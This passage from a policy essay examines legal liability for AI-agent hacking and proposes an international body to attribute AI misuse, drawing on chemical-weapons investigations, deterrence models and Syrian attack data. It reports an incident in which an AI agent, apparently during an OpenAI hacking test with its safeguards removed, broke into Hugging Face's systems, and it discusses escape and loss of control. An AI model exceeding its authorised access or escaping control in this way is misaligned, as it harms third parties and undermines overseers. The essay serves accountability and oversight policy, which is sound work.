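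The gap is more serious in criminal law. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, as saying he would not look to the statute in its present form for these cases. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the intrusion would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The comparison doesn't solve the problem, because an AI agent, unlike an employee, cannot legally have a guilty mind.

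Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, argues that only the first company whose agents broke into a computer could truthfully say it didn't know they might. After several incidents, he thinks, the next one is at least "knowing". His argument is good for negligence but doubtful under the hacking statute, because a company can know that agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that its own are breaking into a particular one.

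Holding military commanders responsible raises the same difficulty. Malik and colleagues discuss the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, in which the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges ruled that commanders could not be convicted for negligence alone. A commander needed information that put them on notice of crimes, and "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". The International Criminal Court's statute also covers commanders who "should have known", but it still concerns crimes committed by a commander's forces, and software can't commit a crime. A commander who knows only that a system might attack a hospital could therefore escape conviction even though the state is fully responsible.

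Saito and colleagues find a related problem in the Red Cross's guidance on when civilians lose their protection from attack in war. Someone who plants a mine directly causes the harm it does later, because they fixed in advance what would set it off. Someone who launches an autonomous hacking system, however, leaves many of the important decisions to the system. So although this person has started an attack, the guidance seems to put them in the same class as a weapons researcher, who takes no direct part in the fighting.

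Civil law has a smaller gap. If a developer took every reasonable precaution and its model still did something unforeseeable, a negligence claim fails and the victim bears the loss. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes closing this gap by treating advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity, like blasting with explosives, so that the developer pays even if it was careful. This seems too broad as a rule for all advanced AI, because American courts usually reserve that category for uncommon activities, and more than a billion people use AI. It makes much more sense for tests like OpenAI's, in which a company removes a model's safeguards and has it attempt hacking tasks. Few organisations run such tests, no precaution makes them completely safe, and the company that chooses to run one can pay for the damage more easily than a stranger whose systems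 are hit.

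## What would an attribution body for AI misuse need?

All of these legal claims depend on facts, but no international organisation is responsible for establishing the facts about AI-enabled harms. The most thorough inquiry so far, into the Hugging Face intrusion, happened only because OpenAI agreed to it. The closest model for a permanent attribution body is the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which identifies perpetrators of chemical weapons attacks, but AI differs from chemical weapons in ways that would require a different design.

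### Where the chemical precedent fails

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all use of chemical weapons, so once investigators have shown that someone dropped chlorine on a town, nobody needs to argue about whether the act was wrong. No treaty defines prohibited AI misuse in this way, and defenders and attackers can use the same model to find flaws in widely used software. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, makes a related point about the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. States founded it after the atomic bomb had made the danger clear, whereas experts still debate whether and how advanced AI will threaten global security.

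An AI attribution body would therefore have to choose its cases by the harm rather than by the technology. It could cover deaths, injuries and serious damage across a border in which an AI system played a material part. It would probably have to leave out ordinary spying, because most governments spy and few would join a body that might expose them. The loss would be significant, since it would exclude cases like the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to China.

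Another difference is that companies hold most of the key records in an AI case, whereas the Syrian government held those on the attacks in Syria. A treaty can bind only its member states, so each of them would have to pass a law binding the companies on its territory. But a few companies in a few countries run the strongest hosted models, so a handful of national laws would cover most of the prompts and logs.

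Unfortunately, those countries are also the ones most able to refuse. Syria was a small state that relied on Russia's veto in the Security Council, whereas the United States and China have their own. Majority voting let the OPCW's members get around Russia's vetoes, but the OPCW has never itself named a permanent member as the culprit. Wasil noted in 2024 that it had not opened an official investigation into Russia's alleged use of chemical weapons in Ukraine, although the United States had publicly accused Russia. An attribution body can evidently keep operating despite a great power's hostility, but there is no good example of one investigating a great power.

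### Earlier proposals for cyberattacks

Lawyers and security experts have already faced many of these problems with ordinary hacking. Shany and Schmitt review three proposals for an international body to attribute cyberattacks. The proposals came from Microsoft and two American research organisations, the Atlantic Council and RAND. The last column lists objections from Shany and Schmitt's workshops with officials, lawyers and technical experts.

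| Proposal | Who would investigate | What they would do | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council, 2014 | A council of states | Attribute attacks, then recommend ways to calm the dispute or refer it to another body | Too little detail; open to political pressure |
| Microsoft, 2016 | Experts from governments and companies | Investigate, publish some of the findings, and review other people's attributions | Doubts about Microsoft's motives; states may not want to share the job with companies |
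| RAND, 2017 | Private experts, with no governments involved | Choose their own cases and attribute them, leaving any response to others | Governments would have little influence, and can hire private firms anyway |

Nobody has built any of the three. Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation set up the CyberPeace Institute in 2019, but it mainly produces information that helps others attribute attacks.

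Shany and Schmitt concluded that states with strong cyber forces had little interest in such a body. These states can already identify attackers with their own intelligence and respond with their own weapons and sanctions. Some also prefer the law to stay unclear because that leaves them freer to act. The workshops' rules barred anyone from revealing who said what, so readers can't tell which governments hold these views.

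Their own proposal is to build a body for those who would benefit most: states with little investigative capacity, states that want allies to join them in an accusation, and organisations that impose sanctions, such as the EU. This is a sensible way to find members. But the proposal leaves the main design choices open, including who can start an investigation, how investigators get evidence and whether the accused can contest it.

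RAND's consortium would be hard for governments to influence, but its main problem for AI is that it could examine a developer's records only by invitation, as METR did. Microsoft's version would give a role to the industry under investigation. Only governments can make a company open its records, so states should create the body by treaty and then leave its staff to run the investigations, as the OPCW's members do with the IIT.

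### Opening a case and finishing it

An attribution body for AI misuse would first need a way to start investigations that no accused party can block. The FFM took more than five years to confirm the Kafr Zeita attack, and the IIT could not begin its work on the case until then. An AI body should use one investigation to establish both what happened and who did it. The body's director and any government whose territory suffered the harm should be able to start a case. The director should also accept reports from companies and the public, because outsiders often notice problems first. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

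Members will want some check on the director. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a good check for challenge inspections, which one member can demand of another at short notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so a suspect needs a large majority to block it. Yet no member demanded a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, probably because a demand amounts to a public accusation, which is a good reason to let the director open cases without waiting for a government to accuse another.

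The mandate also has to outlast the case, which the JIM's did not. Like the IIT's, it should continue until two-thirds of the members vote to end it, and the staff should still finish any open cases after that vote. Funding should come from regular dues, because a government could otherwise end an awkward investigation by withholding its contribution.

### Getting the records and protecting secrets

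Speed matters more for an AI body than it did for the IIT, because a provider may delete its logs after 30 days. The body should be able to send a company a preservation notice on the first day of a case, requiring it to copy and keep specified records. The company could wait to hand them over until a court or regulator had considered the request. Police already use a similar procedure under the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty with about 80 parties. One country can ask another to have a company preserve records for at least 60 days, which allows time for a formal request to obtain them. The United States is a party, but Russia and China are not.

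A preservation notice needs to cover the model as well as the logs. METR's team could not run the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. A developer should have to keep the exact version involved and let investigators test it on the developer's computers.

Companies and governments will share secrets only if they trust the body to protect them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most advanced AI models, has some useful rules on this. Developers could require compliance auditors to work on the premises and could restrict their note-taking and copying. They could also delete sensitive passages from the published version of a safety assessment. But a federal or participating state official who thought a developer had deleted too much could ask a senior Commerce Department official to review the deletions and rule within 30 days.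 METR's team had no such protection against excessive deletions when OpenAI reviewed its report.

Investigators must be able to show later that nobody has altered the evidence, so a complete ban on copying would be wrong for attribution. They could leave the files with the company and take only the hashes, which reveal almost nothing about the contents.

Secret intelligence is harder to handle because the accused can't answer evidence they haven't seen. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled an order freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, partly because the authorities had not told him the evidence against him. A sensible rule would let investigators use secret intelligence as a lead or to support other evidence, but never as the only basis for naming someone.

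### Staff, proof and dissent

An attribution body needs its own computers and a choice of open-weight models, so that it never has to rely on a suspect's model as METR's team did. Ten inquiries a year that each used as much computing as METR's would cost about $4 million, compared with an OPCW budget of more than €70 million. Hiring will be a bigger difficulty than paying for computing, because AI companies pay their researchers far more than international organisations can. Borrowing staff from those companies would create conflicts of interest, so the body would need strict rules on who works on which case.

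An attribution body also has to publish its standard of proof before it takes its first case. "Reasonable grounds" would be a suitable minimum for naming someone. The body should separately grade the evidence on the model, the developer, the operator and any state behind the operator.

An attribution body needs a formal procedure for investigators who disagree, which the OPCW lacked over Douma, and the accused should also have a formal right to object. Under the international rules on air accidents, the main states involved normally get 60 days to comment on a draft report. If the investigators reject a comment, the state can have it attached to the final version. Under a similar rule, a developer or government could have its objections published with the report without being able to change the finding, which is much better than letting it delete passages.

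### Who receives the findings

None of the bodies that received reports from the JIM or the IIT had to act on them. But the 2018 decision also requires the OPCW to share information with a UN office in Geneva that prepares evidence on Syria for prosecutors. This is useful because prosecutors can act without a diplomatic vote.

An attribution body should send each report to the victim's government and to the government with authority over the suspect. The latter should have to state publicly, within a fixed time, what it will do. The body should also send the evidence to prosecutors and to bodies that impose sanctions. Shany and Schmitt point out that the EU's cyber sanctions rules don't specify how much evidence is needed to sanction someone, and don't require the member state proposing a name to share its intelligence with the others. An independent report would help with both problems.

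### Candour and blame

A developer has the best information about why its model did harm, but it has good reason to keep quiet if that information could be used against it in a lawsuit. Air accident investigators deal with a similar problem by leaving blame to others. International rules make prevention the only purpose of their work. In the United States, nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. NASA also runs a confidential reporting scheme for pilots and other aviation workers, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise someone who reports an unintentional violation to it within ten days.

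The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a U.S. House bill from June 2026, uses the same idea. Developers would have to report certain incidents to the Commerce Department, but nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. The developer would still be liable if someone proved the case with independently obtained information. This protection wouldn't prevent investigators from using the report to identify an outside hacker.

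However, the protection goes too far by covering the "information submitted" as well as the report itself. It bars governments from using that information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. A developer could put its most damaging facts in a report and then make regulators prove they had learned each one elsewhere. The bill also provides for sharing reports only with other American agencies, so an international body might never see them.

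This model works less well for establishing who was responsible. Pilots and airlines usually want to prevent the next crash, but a hacker has no interest in helping investigators. Even when the harm is accidental, an attribution body has to examine the developer's conduct, so it cannot promise not to blame anyone.

Separate investigations can overcome much of this difficulty, as they did after a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. The Dutch Safety Board established that the weapon was a Buk missile but did not say who had fired it. A criminal investigation by five countries traced the missile to a Russian military brigade, and a Dutch court later convicted three men in their absence.

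A body investigating AI misuse could have separate safety and attribution teams, with a rule about what they share. Logs, prompts and test results existed before the investigation, so both teams should get them. What employees tell the safety team in interviews should stay with that team, unless it reveals an immediate danger. The attribution team would miss some confessions, but it would keep the more reliable evidence. Developers could supply engineers to explain their systems, as aircraft manufacturers do in American crash investigations, provided the engineers take no part in writing the conclusions.

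### What current laws and bills provide

Several laws and bills would give an attribution body some of the information it needs. Sidhu and colleagues compare the European and Californian laws in the table. They also report that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act uses California's definition of an incident.

| Law or bill | Status | Deadline for reporting | Does it cover harm that did not happen? |
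|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Law | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | No |
| California's SB 53 | Law | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Partly; it covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill, June 2026 | 7 days, or sooner for an imminent danger | Yes, including serious harm that only luck prevented |
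| FRONTIER Act | House bill, July 2026 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Partly; loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt |

Under SB 53, the Hugging Face intrusion would not count as a reportable loss of control, because nobody died or was injured. It would count under the FRONTIER Act, but a 72-hour deadline would have changed little, because OpenAI disclosed its role the day after discovering it. The broader duty in the AI Incident Reporting Act could have made more difference. If the bill had been in force and covered the model, OpenAI would probably have had to report the first warning signs, from late May, within a week, more than a month before the attack. The company might have relied on the bill's exception for behaviour in tests designed to elicit it, though it is not clear that a test of hacking skill is designed to elicit an escape.

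These rules do much less to preserve evidence. The FRONTIER Act would make developers keep compliance audits for five years after they retire a model, and the largest developers would have to keep safety assessments and supporting material for at least five years. Those records would help show what a developer knew, but they are different from the prompts and logs of a particular attack. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty laws and other instruments on AI and finds that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system. None fully specifies what someone has to preserve when a system is stopped.

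Perez also mentions the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July that concerns the power to stop an AI system. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power over models that present an imminent catastrophic risk. Stopping a dangerous system is more important than studying it, but a sudden shutdown can erase the most perishable evidence. An order to stop should list what the company must copy first, unless the delay would put people at risk.

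All three American bills were still proposals in the autumn, among dozens of AI bills in Congress that Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, describes. The FRONTIER Act has made the most visible progress:

- It began as part of the broader Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.
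- Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it separately on 23 July with five cosponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports.
- In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

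*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 17 September 2026) reported that none of the bills had reached the House floor. On 4 October, Perez wrote that Congress had still not enacted a federal system for stopping AI. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

### Testing the design on three cases

Suppose 40 states, including the United States and most of Europe but not China or Russia, set up a body with the powers above. The table shows how strong its evidence would probably be in three situations.

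| Question | Hosted model, cooperative developer | Open-weight model, state unit | Developer shielded by its government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model acted? | Strong | Fairly strong if investigators find the attackers' files | Weak for an unreleased model |
| Who was the operator? | Strong on the account, weaker on the person | Weak | Fairly strong if traces lead to the company |
| Was a state behind it? | Depends on payments and intelligence | Depends almost entirely on intelligence | Weak |
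| What did the developer do? | Strong | Fairly strong if the developer cooperates | Weak |

In one scenario, a gang uses a model hosted by a cooperative American developer to shut down a port in a member state. The state's government refers the case to the attribution body on the first day, and the body sends preservation notices to the developer and the cloud companies. The port's logs contain an unusual error message that the attacking agent must have read, so the developer searches its own logs for that message and finds the account. The prompts show that the operator named the port as the target, which rules out an accident. Investigators then test the same version of the model to learn whether it normally refuses such requests.

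The account may belong to someone whose password the gang stole. Police would then have to find the gang, but the body would already have established what the person using the account wanted and whether the developer's safeguards worked.

The case of a state unit using an open-weight model resembles the attack on Taiwan. No provider has the prompts, and the operators' own government won't hand over anything. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models while they run. Fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. These are mostly one researcher's ratings, but the result is to be expected, because such a state controls the computers and can switch off any of these mechanisms.

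The body could still compare the victim's logs with any files the attackers had left exposed, and ask cloud companies who had rented the servers. This evidence might well show how the attack worked but not who ordered it. If a member state supplied an intercepted order, investigators could check whether its details matched the logs. If nobody supplied one, the body should report that the evidence on state involvement was insufficient.

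If only member states could ask the body for help, Taiwan would be excluded, even though it is one of the most likely victims of AI-run attacks. Most countries don't recognise Taiwan as a state, and it isn't a member of the UN or the OPCW. The director therefore needs the power to open a case wherever the harm occurred.

If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had belonged to a Chinese company and China had shielded the company by withholding its records, investigators might have traced the agents to the company's servers but learned little about why they attacked.

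The best remaining source might be the company's employees. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. It describes whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as relatively simple because they need no new technology, but warns that nobody knows how effective they would be, since the results depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. An attribution body would need to offer witnesses secure communications and perhaps a safe place to live.

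Baker and colleagues also note that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate itself a violation. The body should publish a refusal as a separate finding and say which records would have settled the question. It shouldn't treat the refusal as proof of an attack, because the government may be protecting trade secrets or unrelated military work. This gives an innocent company's government a reason to open the records, since they may be the only way to prove the harm was an accident.

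The U.S. government might also be the one doing the shielding. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so harm from an American military operation might never appear in an incident report under that bill.

### The case against

An AI attribution body would be useful for persuading countries that don't automatically trust the accusing state's intelligence, and for victims that have no strong intelligence service of their own. Some governments would say it is unnecessary because intelligence agencies and companies already attribute attacks, and the Salisbury poisoning partly supports them. Shany and Schmitt recount that twenty of Britain's partners began expelling Russian diplomats in March 2018, more than two weeks before the OPCW confirmed which poison it was, so they evidently didn't need the confirmation. Britain wanted it anyway,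 probably to persuade countries less inclined to trust British intelligence.

A second, realistic worry is that developers would respond by keeping fewer records, since a company can't hand over logs it never made. National laws would have to set a minimum period for keeping logs. The period could be fairly short, because a preservation notice would protect the records of specific accounts for longer.

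The body's files would contain stolen passwords, details of software flaws and secrets from competing companies, so spies would target it, as they did the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Leaving most evidence on its owners' premises would reduce the damage from a break-in. It would not protect the intelligence that governments supplied, so some governments would share less.

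Mistakes are a more serious concern. A false finding from a respected international body could do more harm than a false claim from a company, because more people would believe it. Publishing the grades, the dissents and the accused's reply would make errors easier to find. Having no body is also dangerous, because governments will make accusations anyway, often with less evidence and no way for the accused to answer.

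The objection that the leading AI states would refuse to join is harder to answer, but there is one encouraging precedent. In October 1904, Russian warships fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats, and killed two fishermen. Britain and Russia came close to war, then agreed to let an international commission of naval officers establish the facts and decide who was to blame. The commission found that no torpedo boats had been there, and Russia paid compensation. Both governments accepted the inquiry because neither wanted to fight over a mistake. The United States and China might see the value of such a commission if one country's AI agents attacked the other without orders.

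But they might not agree on one in time, and a body without either country would be much weaker. If China stayed out, the body could still investigate many attacks from outside the country, as the IIT did in Syria. Without the United States, it would lose its legal route to the logs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and even the case with the cooperative developer would again depend on an invitation. American participation therefore matters more than the number of members. Congress could provide the most important part without a treaty, by requiring American providers to honour the body's preservation notices.

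## Does attribution deter when no punishment follows?

An attribution body can name a culprit, but punishment is up to governments and courts, which often do nothing. Naming might still deter attackers who care enough about their reputations. If most attackers don't, the body can help victims and future prosecutors but won't prevent many attacks by itself.

### A simple model

Suppose a government is considering a secret attack and weighs only its own gains and losses. It refrains if:

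B < (q − f)(r + e·s)

Suppose a state is deciding whether to carry out an attack from which it would gain B. Investigators blame it with probability q if it is guilty and f if it is innocent. Being named does it harm r, through lost trade, allies or prestige. Enforcement, such as sanctions, prosecution or force, follows with probability e and does it further harm s.

The model subtracts f because only the extra risk of blame can deter. A government that expects blame whatever it does has little reason to hold back. The table uses invented numbers, with B = 10, r = 4 and s = 40.

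| Situation | q | f | e | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair attribution, no enforcement | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | Attack |
| Perfect attribution, no enforcement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Attack |
| Fair attribution, unlikely enforcement | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 7 | Attack |
| Good attribution, unlikely enforcement | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 11.9 | Refrain |
| Fair attribution, even chance of enforcement | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 12 | Refrain |

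In this example, even perfect attribution does not deter the attack without enforcement, because the attacker loses only 4 from being named. Naming alone could deter only an attacker that would lose more than 10 from the publicity. With a 25% chance of enforcement, though, better attribution is enough to change the attacker's decision. Improving attribution therefore helps most when some punishment is already likely.

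*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) applies a similar condition to coalitions that vote on whether to retaliate. The attacker attacks if the chance of retaliation is below B/(B + C), where B is its gain from the attack and C is its loss from retaliation. If B is 10 and C is 40, any chance above 20% deters. The formula is based on the assumption that retaliation wipes out the attacker's gain, which is often too optimistic, since nobody can take back stolen data.

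### When better attribution backfires

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several possible attackers and one defender. The defender sees an imperfect signal of whether an attack happened and who did it, then decides whether to retaliate. As in the simple model, each attacker compares its gain with the extra risk of retaliation that attacking brings.

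The attackers affect each other even if they never cooperate. If North Korea attacks more often, the defender suspects North Korea more and Russia less after any attack, so Russia has more reason to attack. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence exploited this by using North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

Baliga and colleagues prove that four kinds of improvement always strengthen deterrence:

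- The defender detects more attacks and always identifies the culprits in the newly detected ones.
- It detects more attacks while identifying culprits as accurately as before.
- It has fewer false alarms.
- It misses some attacks completely that it would otherwise have noticed but not pinned on the culprit with enough confidence to retaliate.

The last of these helps, surprisingly, because misreading one country's attack makes the defender less sure what a genuine attack by another looks like.

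Two other improvements can backfire. One is detecting more attacks whose culprits are especially hard to identify. In an invented example, Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, it misses a third of Israeli attacks, and one type of signal can come only from a Saudi attack. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran is no longer sure enough to retaliate after an apparently Saudi attack, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, Iran also becomes less sure who is behind apparently Israeli attacks. It ends up never retaliating, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

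The other danger is pursuing too much certainty. Suppose the United States sees suspicious traffic from North Korean servers in 75% of North Korean attacks, but also 25% of the time when there was no attack. With the payoffs that Baliga and colleagues choose, North Korea takes 25% of its opportunities to attack. Now suppose American analysts discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses and that they can find in a quarter of its attacks. Suspicious traffic without the snippet then looks more like a false alarm, so the United States retaliates less often in those cases, and North Korea's attack rate rises to 33%.

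Something similar could happen with AI. If governments got used to seeing a provider's logs in every good attribution, they might hesitate to act against an attacker who used an open-weight model, even when the other evidence was strong.

Baliga and colleagues also find that giving the defender a milder way to retaliate can weaken deterrence, because a defender unsure who attacked may choose it over a harsher one it would otherwise have used. Public attribution is about the mildest response available. They don't discuss attribution bodies, but their result suggests that governments may refer an attack to investigators instead of punishing it.

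The defender's best remedy in the model is to commit to a policy in advance, which makes every attacker attack less often. The policy should concentrate on the attackers that respond most to threats, who may not be the most aggressive, rather than be harsher in every case. It may be milder when the evidence is ambiguous.

AI could change these results in either direction. Shared AI tools make attackers harder to tell apart, but *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that AI may also improve attribution by processing large amounts of complex evidence. A defender who captured an attacking agent might be able to test how it responds to threats, though this would be of little use if the attacker could update the agent.

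### When a victim should stay silent

Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender would benefit from retaliating if it knew who was guilty. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) drop that assumption in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*. In their "blame game", an attacker is either vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it, or invulnerable, and the victim may not know which. The victim benefits from blaming a vulnerable attacker but looks weak if it blames an invulnerable one. Staying silent also hurts the victim, mainly through public anger.

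An unsure victim should publicly blame the attacker if it puts the chance that the attacker is vulnerable above (C − n)/(g + C). Here C is the loss from blaming an invulnerable attacker, n is the loss from staying silent and g is the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker. If C = 6, n = 1 and g = 4, the threshold is 50%. If public anger raises n to 4, the threshold drops to 20%. A government under pressure may therefore accuse someone on weak grounds.

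A victim who knows that the attacker is invulnerable should blame it only if staying silent would be worse. Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why Syria didn't immediately blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Syria had no good way to respond, so an accusation would only have drawn attention to its weakness.

In this model, an invulnerable attacker always attacks, however good the victim's attribution is. This result is a useful warning, but the model has only two players and one round. A victim who can't punish an attacker may still want to warn other targets, persuade allies or preserve evidence for a trial. An attacker may also become vulnerable later, as Syria's President Bashar al-Assad did.

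### Chemical attacks in Syria

Syria is a good test because investigators repeatedly blamed a government that was still fighting. In *Nowhere to Hide*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a Berlin think tank, Schneider and Lütkefend (2019) list 336 chemical attacks for which they found credible evidence. They attribute about 98% of the attacks to the government and the rest to Islamic State. The table groups the attacks around the main events.

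| Period | Attacks | Average per month | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 to 31 December 2012 | 3 | n/a | First recorded attacks |
| 2013 | 35 | 3 | Sarin attacks near Damascus in August; Syria joins the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| 2014 | 88 | 7 | The OPCW sets up the FFM |
| 1 January to 6 August 2015 | 86 | 12 | Heavy fighting in Idlib province |
| 7 August to 31 December 2015 | 12 | 2.5 | The Security Council creates the JIM; Russia joins the war |
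| 1 January 2016 to 7 April 2018 | 112 | 4 | The JIM blames Syria in 2016 and 2017; American strike in April 2017; Russian vetoes end the JIM |
| 8 April 2018 to January 2019 | 0 | 0 | American, British and French strikes; the OPCW's members vote for attribution |

Attacks were already falling before the JIM was created, from 30 on the list in May 2015 to 12 in June and 7 in July. The peak coincided with a rebel offensive that took most of Idlib province that spring. The prospect of an investigation may have contributed to the decline, but the end of the offensive fits the timing better. Attacks then continued at about four a month until April 2018, and the JIM was at work for most of that time.

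SNHR's lower count has a similar pattern. Its *Between Pain and Agony* (2024) records 56 government attacks in the five months between March 2015, when the Security Council condemned the use of chlorine as a weapon, and the creation of the JIM, and 59 in all the years since. Another SNHR report, from early 2018, counts four attacks after Russia vetoed the JIM's renewal. Four attacks are too few to show that the veto encouraged Syria, especially as the government was preparing a major offensive near Damascus anyway.

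Force seems to have had a clearer effect than naming the perpetrator. Schneider and Lütkefend found no more sarin attacks after the American missile strike of April 2017, which punished a sarin attack, but chlorine attacks continued. Chlorine attacks stopped too after the strikes of April 2018, which punished a chlorine attack. They conclude that the strikes restored deterrence both times. This is plausible, but it rests on two cases, and nobody outside the Syrian government knew how much sarin it had left.

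In both cases, the governments that used force relied on their own intelligence rather than waiting for international investigators. American missiles hit Shayrat airbase three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, more than six months before the JIM blamed Syria. The 2018 strikes came a week after the attack on Douma, almost five years before the IIT reported on it.

### Why the decline after 2018 proves little

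Chemical attacks in Syria almost ended after April 2018. SNHR's *The Syrian regime launched 216 chemical attacks including 183 additional attacks* gives the total number of attacks by the government up to August 2018, and by November 2024 that total had risen by only one. GPPi dates the last reported attack to 19 May 2019.

The timing makes it hard to credit attribution for the decline in attacks. The JIM had closed in November 2017 and the IIT began work in June 2019, so the attacks dwindled while no international team was naming culprits. The OPCW's members voted for attribution in June 2018, which may have worried Syria. But by then the US, Britain and France had already carried out their strikes and were threatening more.

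The government also had fewer targets. Douma surrendered the day after the chemical attack there, and the rebels soon lost their last territory around Damascus. According to Schneider and Lütkefend, 123 of the 336 attacks had taken place in that area.

Victory can't be the whole explanation, because the government launched another large offensive in Idlib in late 2019 and apparently did not return to chlorine. Something probably restrained it, and the threat of more missiles is a more likely explanation than the IIT, which had not yet published a report. But there isn't enough evidence to separate their effects.

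In the model's terms, r was low for Assad, whose government was already under heavy sanctions and had Russia's protection. B may have been higher than the death toll from chlorine suggests. Local rescuers counted 19 chlorine attacks and more than 23,000 projectiles of all kinds in the 2018 offensive near Damascus, yet survivors told Schneider and Lütkefend that fear of gas was everywhere. A member of Douma's negotiating committee said people felt more pressure to surrender partly because of "the absence of any international deterrent". The lack of punishment therefore made the weapon more effective as well as less risky to use.

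Schneider and Lütkefend also complain that in 2014 governments referred chlorine attacks to investigators instead of taking decisive action. This resembles the substitution that Baliga and colleagues' result gives reason to worry about. But those governments might not have acted even without an investigation, since the United States had called off planned air strikes the year before.

### What followed the findings

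Most consequences of the JIM's and IIT's findings were mild or late. In January 2017 the United States cited the JIM's findings when it sanctioned 18 Syrian officials, and in March the EU added four military officers to its own sanctions list. In between, Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have made sanctions binding on every country. The American and European sanctions probably had little effect on their targets, because few Syrian officers kept money in the West by then.

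After the IIT's first report, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used at Ltamenah and where it had made them. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the OPCW's members voted by 87 to 15 to suspend its rights to vote and hold office in the organisation. This is the clearest example of a penalty that depended on an attribution body, but it was tiny compared with what the government was fighting for.

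Prosecutors in Europe moved more slowly but threatened individuals with punishment. In November 2023, French judges issued arrest warrants for Assad, his brother Maher and two generals over the August 2013 attacks. France's highest court cancelled Assad's warrant in July 2025 because he had been head of state when the judges issued it, but judges issued a new one days later. In Germany, human rights groups filed a criminal complaint in 2020 about the 2013 attacks and Khan Shaykhun, but a complaint only asks prosecutors to investigate. Neither the JIM nor the IIT had investigated the 2013 attacks, so the French case did not rest on a finding by either.

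Besides handing documents to the OPCW, the new Syrian government arrested a man in July who, the authorities say, ran sarin depots and weapons production, according to AFP's *Syria says arrested Assad-era officer specialising in chemical weapons* (2026). Alzoubi's *Syria* (2026) reports that Syrian courts have charged several dozen people with serious crimes committed before or after Assad's fall.

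In August a Damascus court sentenced Assad, who is in Moscow, to death in his absence. *A Sentence in Damascus and An Accused in Moscow* (Abdulghany and Roth, 2026) calls the conviction a milestone but finds glaring problems with the trial. Human Rights Watch also urged the government to deal with legal issues that the first verdicts raised (*Syria*, 2026). In *A Verdict with No Public Record*, Abdulghany (2026) reports that the court had still not published its reasoned judgment by 19 November. Without it, outsiders can't properly check how the judges reached their verdict.

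In *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, Abdulghany (2026) argues that prosecutors in trials for chemical attacks should charge a detainee only if they can identify a specific incident and evidence. The attribution reports could help because they already link particular attacks to the Syrian air force and sometimes to a unit. Prosecutors would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what each defendant did.

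### Can late punishment deter?

Delay makes punishment a much weaker deterrent. Suppose enforcement still inflicts a loss of 40 on the attacker, but ten years later. If the attacker values each year 10% less than the one before, that loss is equivalent to about 14 today. If the attacker also thinks there is only a 20% chance that enforcement will ever happen, the expected loss is about 2.8. Adding the loss of 4 from being named and multiplying by 0.5 for fair attribution gives 3.4, far below the gain of 10.

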